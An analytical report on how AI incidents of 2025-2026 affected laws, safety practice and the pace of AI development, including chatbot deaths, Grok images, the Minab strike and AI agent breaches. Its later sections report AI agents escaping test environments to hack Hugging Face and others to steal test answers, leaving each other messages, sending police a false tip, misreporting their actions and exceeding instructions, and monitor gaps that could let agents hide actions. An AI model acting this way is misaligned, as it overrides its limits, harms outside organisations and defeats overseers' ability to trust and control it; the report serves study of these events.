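An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible. Passing is only weak evidence for the explanation, but failing almost rules it out. A smoking gun is strong evidence when found, but its absence means little, because many boards keep brief minutes that may leave it out.

The last two columns come from Bayes' theorem. If p is the initial belief, a is the chance of finding the evidence if the incident was the cause, and b is the chance if it was not, the new belief is

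pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the evidence is an internal memo that names the incident as the reason for slowing down. The chance of such a memo is 0.9 if the incident was the cause. It is still 0.3 if the incident was not the cause, because caution sounds better than a shortage of money. If the researcher's prior probability p that the incident was the cause is 0.3, the memo raises it to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or about 0.56. If a thorough search finds no such memo, the probability falls to about 0.06.

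The answer depends heavily on the reader's initial belief. The same memo raises a probability of 0.1 to only 0.25, and one of 0.5 to 0.75. Two people who disagree after reading it may therefore agree completely about how strong the memo is as evidence.

More evidence helps only if it is independent of the evidence already counted. Suppose delivery records show that the company's chips arrived on time, which has a probability of 0.8 if the incident was the cause and 0.4 if it was not. The probability that the incident was the cause then rises from 0.56 to 0.72. A press release copied from the memo should leave the probability at 0.56, but counting it as new evidence as strong as the memo would raise it to 0.79.

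Researchers should write down the two likelihoods before they open the files, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a memo was exactly what one would expect. Process tracing gives the probability that the incident caused a decision, not the size of the effect. If there is a 56 per cent chance that the incident caused a four-month delay, the expected delay is a little over two months. That is the delay at one company, and its rivals may have carried on as before.

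### Conditional forecasts

People can also estimate the effect of an incident before it happens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a similar practice in nuclear engineering called event tree analysis, in which engineers start from an event such as a loss of coolant and work forward through its possible outcomes. The paper notes that for catastrophic AI risks, people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them.

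A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some event occurs. Call the event C and the outcome U. A forecaster's overall probability has to be the average of the two possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

If an event C happens, the forecast for an outcome U shifts by P(U given C) − P(U). Suppose C is an AI agent closing a large port by 2030, and U is a law by 2032 that requires a licence to train the most powerful models. A forecaster gives C a 20 per cent chance, and thinks the law is 30 per cent likely if the port closes and 10 per cent likely if it doesn't. Her overall forecast for the law is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 14 per cent. It would rise by 16 percentage points if the port closed and fall by 4 if it didn't.

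An event that would shift a forecast a long way may still be too unlikely to be worth watching. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore measures the value of information, which combines the two shifts with their probabilities. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a new probability q and an old one p, it is

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

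The value of information is P(C) × KL for the forecast if C happens, plus P(not C) × KL for the forecast if it doesn't. Dividing this by its maximum, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that learning whether C happens should remove on average. For the port, that share is about 5.6 per cent.

### What the conditional trees found

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure for the institute to find early indicators of extreme AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Each named events that were at least 10 per cent likely and would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and used a quick round to select some of them. They then asked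 eight superforecasters and 11 experts for careful forecasts on these.

The superforecasters began with an average extinction probability of 0.25 per cent and the experts with 17 per cent. Of the possible events by 2030, both groups found an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" the most informative. In this event, AI systems shut many people in a country out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. On average, it multiplied the experts' forecasts by 1.9 and the superforecasters' by about 13.

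The second figure comes from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. The other seven hardly changed their forecasts on average. One extreme answer in a group of eight can represent a real minority opinion, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, but it should not be treated as the opinion of the group.

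Their questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Even so, the disempowerment event would remove only about 3.6 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty and 1.3 per cent of the experts'. Perhaps no event before 2030 could greatly reduce uncertainty about 2100. The forecasts were also unstable. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction rose from 0.25 to 0.94 per cent, mostly because two of them changed their minds.

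McCaslin and colleagues report that several forecasters at first gave impossible answers, rating the event and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people can make accurate conditional forecasts, and even less on forecasts for several decades ahead. Questions about a law or a release date within two or three years would be easier to check, and more useful for judging most AI incidents.

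### An incident can be evidence without being a cause

A conditional forecast reflects both what an event causes and what it reveals, so these results don't show that experts think a warning shot would cause the risk of extinction to nearly double. A falling barometer, for example, is evidence that a storm is coming, but it doesn't cause the storm. McCaslin and colleagues state that the links in their trees need not be causal, and that they did not ask about causes in the interviews.

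A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that a warning shot is evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it may also frighten leaders into acting, so it could reduce the risk overall. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful response. In another of its studies, in which escalating warning shots killed many people or did great damage, the worried participants expected the risk to fall, mostly for the reason the commenter gave.

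The absence of an event can also be informative. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, worried participants said that years of progress without certain dangerous abilities would make them less worried, although the absence of those abilities would prevent nothing by itself. Similarly, the superforecasters in the conditional trees study lowered their estimate of extinction if no safe, human-level AI existed by 2070, probably because they thought there might then be no human-level AI of any kind.

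An incident's value as evidence about the risk of disaster can differ greatly from its effect on that risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose nobody knows whether AI systems are dangerous or safe. A major incident is more likely if they are dangerous, and it always prompts safety work that cuts the risk of disaster by a quarter.

| | Dangerous systems | Safe systems |
|---|---|---|
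| Initial probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of a major incident | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster without an incident | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of disaster after an incident | 15% | 0.75% |

If there is an incident, the probability that the systems are dangerous rises to 72 per cent, and the forecast of disaster is about 11 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent if there is none. The incident therefore nearly triples the forecast, even though it makes disaster less likely whether or not the systems are dangerous. To isolate its effect, we have to keep the probabilities that the systems are dangerous or not fixed at 30 and 70 per cent. The risk would then be 6.7 per cent without an incident and 5 per cent with one.

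The same confusion can affect forecasts about laws. A country where AI agents close a port probably uses a lot of AI, and it might have passed a licensing law even if the port had stayed open.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by asking a more specific question. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) drew 14,103 questions from the research plans of 39 economics papers, and each question had to specify an intervention or a contrast between treatments, an outcome, a population and a numerical scale. For the port, forecasters could compare two worlds in which the same agent has the same flaw and attacks the same port. In one, a technician unplugs the right machine in time by chance, and nobody outside the company finds out. In the other, no technician is there to unplug it, so the port closes and the attack becomes public. This applies the minimal-rewrite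 rule to the future. Whatever the attack reveals about AI is true in both worlds, so any difference between the forecasts is the predicted effect of the closure and the publicity.

Both forecasts should be recorded before anyone knows whether the event will occur. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of public questions based on the institute's study, includes four pairs that ask for the probability of extinction with and without a given event. Only one forecast in each pair can be tested, because the other's condition won't be met. But if the event occurs, the untested forecast still shows what people expected without it, before hindsight could affect their answers.

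## What have misuse and chatbot harms changed so far?

Few people recorded forecasts before the best-known AI harms of 2025 and 2026, so anyone judging their effects has to compare laws and products before and after each one. Four kinds of harm have had time to have effects: deaths after long chatbot use, sexualised images made with Grok, an espionage campaign run largely through Claude, and the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The dates of the legal changes are mostly clear, but it is harder to tell which changes would have happened anyway.

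### Deaths after long chatbot use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they alleged that the chatbot had validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", and OpenAI replied that his misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a girl in Colorado started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

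Nobody can say with confidence what would have happened to these children without chatbots. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and found that the question "would this harm have occurred but for the AI?" can't be answered for a single conversation. The paper also cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress. Many of them would have been unwell anyway, so the estimate doesn't measure how many ChatGPT made worse.

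The companies changed their products without waiting for a verdict. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which play fictional characters. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* reports that OpenAI automatically moves users to it if it estimates that they are under 18, and that they cannot turn the protections off.

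Some changes that follow a death were not caused by it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that a woman with epilepsy died on 12 February 2026. Her parents allege that the model GPT-4o had planned her withdrawal from her medicine. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app the next day, but it had announced that date in January, so her death cannot have been the reason. Earlier complaints that the model was too agreeable may have contributed to the removal.

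New York and California have gone furthest in law. New York passed a law on AI companions in 2025. Since November of that year, it has required operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to have procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). California's first companion-chatbot law took effect in January 2026 and imposes similar duties.

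Both states then passed much stricter laws. On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law. Its main requirements, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026), are independent child-safety audits, yearly risk assessments, crisis procedures, and a notice to parents when a child disables safety settings. A related law bars toys with built-in chatbots for four years. New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), it covers most conversational AI, whether or not the company sells it as a companion. With minors, a chatbot may not flatter, claim to have feelings, or bring up personal matters that the child mentioned in an earlier session.

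The laws have less reach at the national level. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills, warns of a patchwork of conflicting duties, and argues that many of the bills copy measures that failed on social media. McQue reports that technology companies are lobbying states to exempt some of their key products from the rules. Two senators introduced a federal bill in June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026), but at the end of October Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reported that Congress was still "doing little to regulate AI".

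Adam Raine's death cannot have started this process, because California's first bill dates from January 2025, before he died, and New York passed its first law before his parents sued. The death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in Florida in 2024 had already led his mother to campaign for the California bill. Both states were also already regulating social media, and New York's new chatbot law borrows its age checks from the state's law on addictive feeds. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a suit by many states over harm to children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

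If only Adam Raine had survived, California would probably have passed a law similar to Adam's Law under another child's name, perhaps a year or so later. By November 2025 there were already four wrongful-death suits against OpenAI. Some of those families may have sued because the Raines did, but the deaths would have happened anyway. If there had been no chatbot deaths at all, California would still have restricted addictive feeds, as it did on the same day as Adam's Law, but it is hard to see who would have demanded audits of chatbots.

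Newsom's record loosely fits this view. In October 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, and eleven months later he signed Adam's Law. The lawsuits multiplied between the two decisions, but the second bill was also milder and had OpenAI's public support.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. Gomez and colleagues cite a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Grok posted many of the images publicly from its own account, so nobody disputed that AI had made them.

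X first blamed its users. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it threatened to punish anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. Regulators then pressed Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), to change the product. In an October 2026 update, Ofcom, the British media regulator, reported that the company had blocked images of real people in revealing clothes and had later stopped users in Britain from making pornography with Grok. These limits may not have fully worked. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when testers told it that the subjects had not consented.

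Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. In Britain, a 2025 act had already made it a crime to create such images, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. The reaction seems to have brought the British law into force sooner, though probably not by much.

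The investigations have been much slower. Ofcom opened its inquiry into X in January and can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, but by mid-October it had not decided whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because Britain's Online Safety Act has gaps in how it covers chatbots. The European Commission's inquiry was also still open on 3 December. European law already required X to assess the risks of its services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok.

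The most important new rule is the EU's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

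The ban owes a lot to timing. In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The ban was not in that proposal. Members of the European Parliament added it in March 2026, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes. Negotiators agreed on the package in May, and it became law in July. If the scandal had broken after that, campaigners might have waited years for the next revision. Because the EU is generally slow to act, the ban is one of the better candidates for a change of path, although many legislators already disliked these tools and might have found another bill.

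The same package gave companies up to 16 more months to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). The delay was in the Commission's plan from the start, so the Grok scandal did not cause it. On balance, European AI rules probably became looser for most companies in 2026, so looking only at the ban would be misleading.

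Whether the ban will work is unclear. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban took effect that Europeans could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. Parliament's version exempted systems with effective safeguards against such images, which suits large developers that can afford filters and, unlike the small sites, have a reputation to protect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the old ones against X.

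### The espionage campaign run through Claude

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers, very probably working for the Chinese state, had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The company did not name the victims, so outsiders know little about the damage.

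Some politicians were alarmed. Senator Chris Murphy wanted AI regulation to become "a national priority tomorrow", Common Dreams reported. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's law on the most advanced AI models, complained that much of the industry was still seeking a federal ban on state AI rules.

Security experts were more sceptical. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group said he could not believe that attackers got so much more cooperation from AI models than everyone else did. Anthropic gave the doubters some support by admitting in its report that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. In 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests, so an AI-led campaign no longer seems far-fetched. But those break-ins don't show how much of the 2025 campaign Claude carried out, and Anthropic is still the main source on that.

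Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts and improved its detection of similar misuse. Other changes that depended on the campaign are hard to find. Newsom had signed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, six weeks before Anthropic disclosed the campaign. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the law requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Anthropic staff testified to a congressional committee in December 2025, but that same month President Trump signed an executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. The administration had been drafting the order before the disclosure could have had much influence on it.

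Gomez and colleagues' criteria immediately placed a state-sponsored AI espionage campaign in their most urgent class, but the campaign had little legal effect. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, and stealing files will rarely cause either. The victims were also organisations that prefer not to discuss their losses, so none of them campaigned as the Raines did. Any later change in American cyber policy is more likely to be a response to the stronger models and the breaches of 2026, so the effect of the 2025 campaign is almost impossible to isolate.

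### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, much of what follows comes from officials who described it anonymously.

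The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound and had been walled off by 2017. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, which still listed a Revolutionary Guard facility. Before the war, planners used Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence from more than 150 sources and helps choose targets. It cut hours of work to several minutes, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Some officers expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why.

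Staff cuts removed another check, and nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams by about 90 per cent, and the team at the command responsible for the strike had gone from ten people to one.

If the analyst's note had reached the main database, the site would very probably have come off the target list, with or without Maven. Officials say it is unclear whether a review by a civilian-harm specialist would have been enough. Removing Maven would have changed much more, because the plan to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours relied on its speed. Without it, planners might have chosen fewer targets or had more time to look at each one, but the wrong label would still have been in the database.

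AI was probably a contributing cause of the Minab school strike, through speed and misplaced trust, but almost certainly not a sufficient one. Palantir denies that any evidence shows its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not show AI choosing to attack the school by itself. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) treats AI's role as unresolved. Human approval does not settle that question, because a person who has seconds to confirm a recommendation may contribute very little to the decision.

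The dispute matters for AI's trajectory because each explanation suggests a different remedy. Officials who blame the database will repair it, those who blame the cuts may rehire reviewers, and only those who blame Maven are likely to restrict it. The only reported change so far is that Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. One person familiar with the work says these have already caught some errors. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to think that the strike was a war crime, but their report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

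Existing AI law would not help much either. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to a case of military AI targeting and had to discard it at the second step, because AI rules commonly exclude military use. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), published within a month of the strike, describes how the Pentagon was already pushing to use more AI in targeting. Nothing suggests the strike has slowed this.

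In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul because of a misidentification. The Biden administration responded by building up the civilian-harm teams, which its successor then dismantled. The Kabul strike therefore changed practice more than the larger disaster at Minab, but only for a few years. Those teams were one of the things that might have caught the error there.

### Comparing the four

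The table gives the position on the five graphs of the trajectory as of early December 2026. "None" means that no change can be traced to the harm, though one may have occurred.

| Harm | Pace | Direction | Rules | Safety practice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot deaths | None | Fewer companion features for minors | Strict new laws in two states, many bills elsewhere | Age estimates, parental controls, audits to come | None |
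| Grok images | None | Slightly less editing of real people's photos | EU ban; British offence in force sooner | Filters on one product, partly national | None |
| Espionage campaign | None | None | None | Better detection at Anthropic | None |
| Minab strike | None | None | None | New checks inside Maven | None |

These cases broadly support the hypothesis that such harms change product rules more readily than the pace or direction of frontier development. They also suggest narrowing it, because the two consumer harms produced laws and the two security harms did not, even though far more people died at Minab than in any other event in the table. The Minab victims could not vote or sue in the United States, the evidence is secret, and the law exempts the organisation responsible. For chatbots and image tools, legislators could identify a responsible company and borrow a remedy from social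 media law.

The cost of complying probably matters too. A company can add an age check without changing how it trains its next model, which may be why OpenAI could support Adam's Law.

A possible counterexample is the lawsuit that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over harm to young and vulnerable users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict the company's development of models that can improve themselves, unless it can ensure that these share human values. If a court agreed, a case about teenagers and chatbots would restrict frontier research, but that seems unlikely. The allegations are unproven, and the more natural model for an agreement with OpenAI is Meta's settlement, which consisted of money and design changes such as time limits for teenagers. Still, the demand shows that prosecutors are willing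 to connect chatbot harms to frontier development. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so the demand also has some support in the party of a president who opposes state regulation of AI.

California's new audit laws are a weaker counterexample. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that create a framework and a public register for independent AI auditors, covering far more than children's products. But the bills' sponsors spoke of increasingly powerful systems and critical infrastructure, so chatbot deaths may have contributed only to the general mood. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's chatbot law amid warnings that AI could threaten humanity, so fear of frontier AI may have influenced the rules for children's chatbots, rather than the reverse.

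The evidence is also biased toward the hypothesis, because product rules are published and dated, while a small slowdown in research leaves no public record. Suppose the lawsuits led OpenAI to move one in twenty of its engineers from new models to teenage safety. Its next model might arrive a few weeks later, and nobody outside the company could tell that delay from an ordinary one.

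## Did the AI agent breaches of 2026 change the course of AI?

After the AI agent breaches of 2026, two leading companies announced that they had stopped some of their training and gave reasons, whereas ordinary research delays leave no public record. The breaches changed how a few developers test and monitor their models and delayed those developers by some weeks. So far the breaches have had much less effect on the law and no detectable effect on investment.

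### What happened, and when people learned of it

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts over a million AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, and they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

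Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the similar disclosures that followed. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three. In most of these cases, someone was testing a model's hacking skills, and the model reached the real internet through a flaw or misconfiguration in the test environment. The table lists the intrusions with known dates.

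| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who made it public, and when |
|---|---|---|
| May | Gemini hacked three companies | Google, on 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| 13 May | OpenAI agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site | OpenAI in August, in part; an independent researcher later |
| 28 May and 9 June | Agents resembling OpenAI's tried to hack Canada's national library and archives | The research lab Transluce, on 28 September |
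| 18 June | An OpenAI agent entered a portal for Australian health statistics | Australia's prime minister, on 24 September |
| 10–13 July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| 18 July | Anthropic's Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | Anthropic, on 9 October |

Five of the six intrusions happened before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July and became public after it. The disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led people to look for these intrusions, though the breach did not cause them. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) attributes that review to the OpenAI incident. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier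 AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The many reports that autumn therefore partly reflect more searching.

The damage was modest. The agents took some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, and the Australian government said they had not accessed any personal information.

### Pace

OpenAI first stopped research in which its models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored it piece by piece. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

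OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, the breach and signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber danger. In a statement on X, reproduced in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, chief executive Sam Altman attributed the pause to the models' new level of capability and did not mention the breach. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also describes the slowdown as a response to cyber concerns about a new model.

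The breach probably caused OpenAI's first pause in training, and Astra probably made it longer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Altman said in a late July interview that OpenAI had paused training after the Hugging Face incident, the first security incident to affect him "viscerally". OpenAI did not decide until 7 August that Astra might be a critical danger. It may have had early test results before then, so the order of events is good evidence but not proof.

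In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, it revealed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces that pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and competing to look careful, so they had a reason to publicise their pauses.

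In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reports differ on whether the model was delayed (NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026), shelved (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026) or cancelled (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, 2026). These accounts are compatible if OpenAI gave up that version but kept the work behind it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base.

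OpenAI's stated reason was the model's behavior in tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and sometimes went beyond its instructions without asking. OpenAI treated this as separate from the September halt, but a model that oversteps its permissions must have looked riskier two months after the breach than it would have before.

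The delays were short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two smaller models later that month. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. If the largest training run stopped on 21 July and resumed on 1 October, it lost 72 days at most. On 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the two companies that had announced pauses still had the two strongest public models.

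Spending did not slow either. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Companies order chips and buildings long in advance, so a breach in July could hardly have changed the 2026 total. Plans for 2027 and 2028 will better show whether the breaches affected spending.

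### Safety practice

The clearest changes are in how OpenAI runs its tests. Before the breach, it monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the hacking test that went wrong. It now monitors all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the work.

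Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power OpenAI needs for the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, that work therefore runs at about 83 per cent of its former speed (1 divided by 1.2). Unlike a pause, the slowdown lasts as long as the monitoring does, though OpenAI may find methods that use less computing power.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links these changes to both the breach and Astra. OpenAI also admits that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

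The new system has also had gaps. On 22 October two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

Anthropic built a similar tool, which blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the breach, so not everything in its announcement was a response to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could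 predict and verify, and serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing.

### Rules

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make large developers keep the technical means to slow, restrict or shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers, including an AI system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage without its developer intending it. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

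The bill's sponsors cited the breach. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, they also cited two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had restricted because of their hacking skills. A graduated system of federal emergency orders would be hard to draft in two days, so the bill was very probably ready before the breach, much as Kefauver's drug bill was ready before the thalidomide scandal.

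The bill is also poorly suited to this breach. According to Anadolu, it would cover a company only for a system that the company offers to outside users and that earns at least $500 million a year. The model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A shutdown order is also useful only after someone notices the problem, and the agents had been inside Hugging Face for a week or more before an OpenAI alert on 19 July led the company to investigate.

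On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, and the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August. California opened an investigation in early September and issued its own subpoena on 30 September. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey also describes pledges, task forces and other bills, and warns that a lot of this may be "churn". AI executives were due to meet President Trump on 29 September, but Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

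The subpoenas rest on existing consumer-protection and privacy law, so they could have effects sooner than any bill. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI does not belong on the list because the state filed it in June, although reports often mention it alongside the breaches.

### Direction and control

The breach gave companies a reason to put more AI into security work. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives selected defenders access to its models' hacking skills, and said it expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million to help its users build cyber defences. An attack can speed up AI development in this way, though the amounts mentioned are tiny compared with the companies' other spending.

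Nvidia bought Hugging Face after the breach. No public evidence links the two, and a chipmaker has plenty of other reasons to want the largest library of open AI models.

### Public opinion

In October 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

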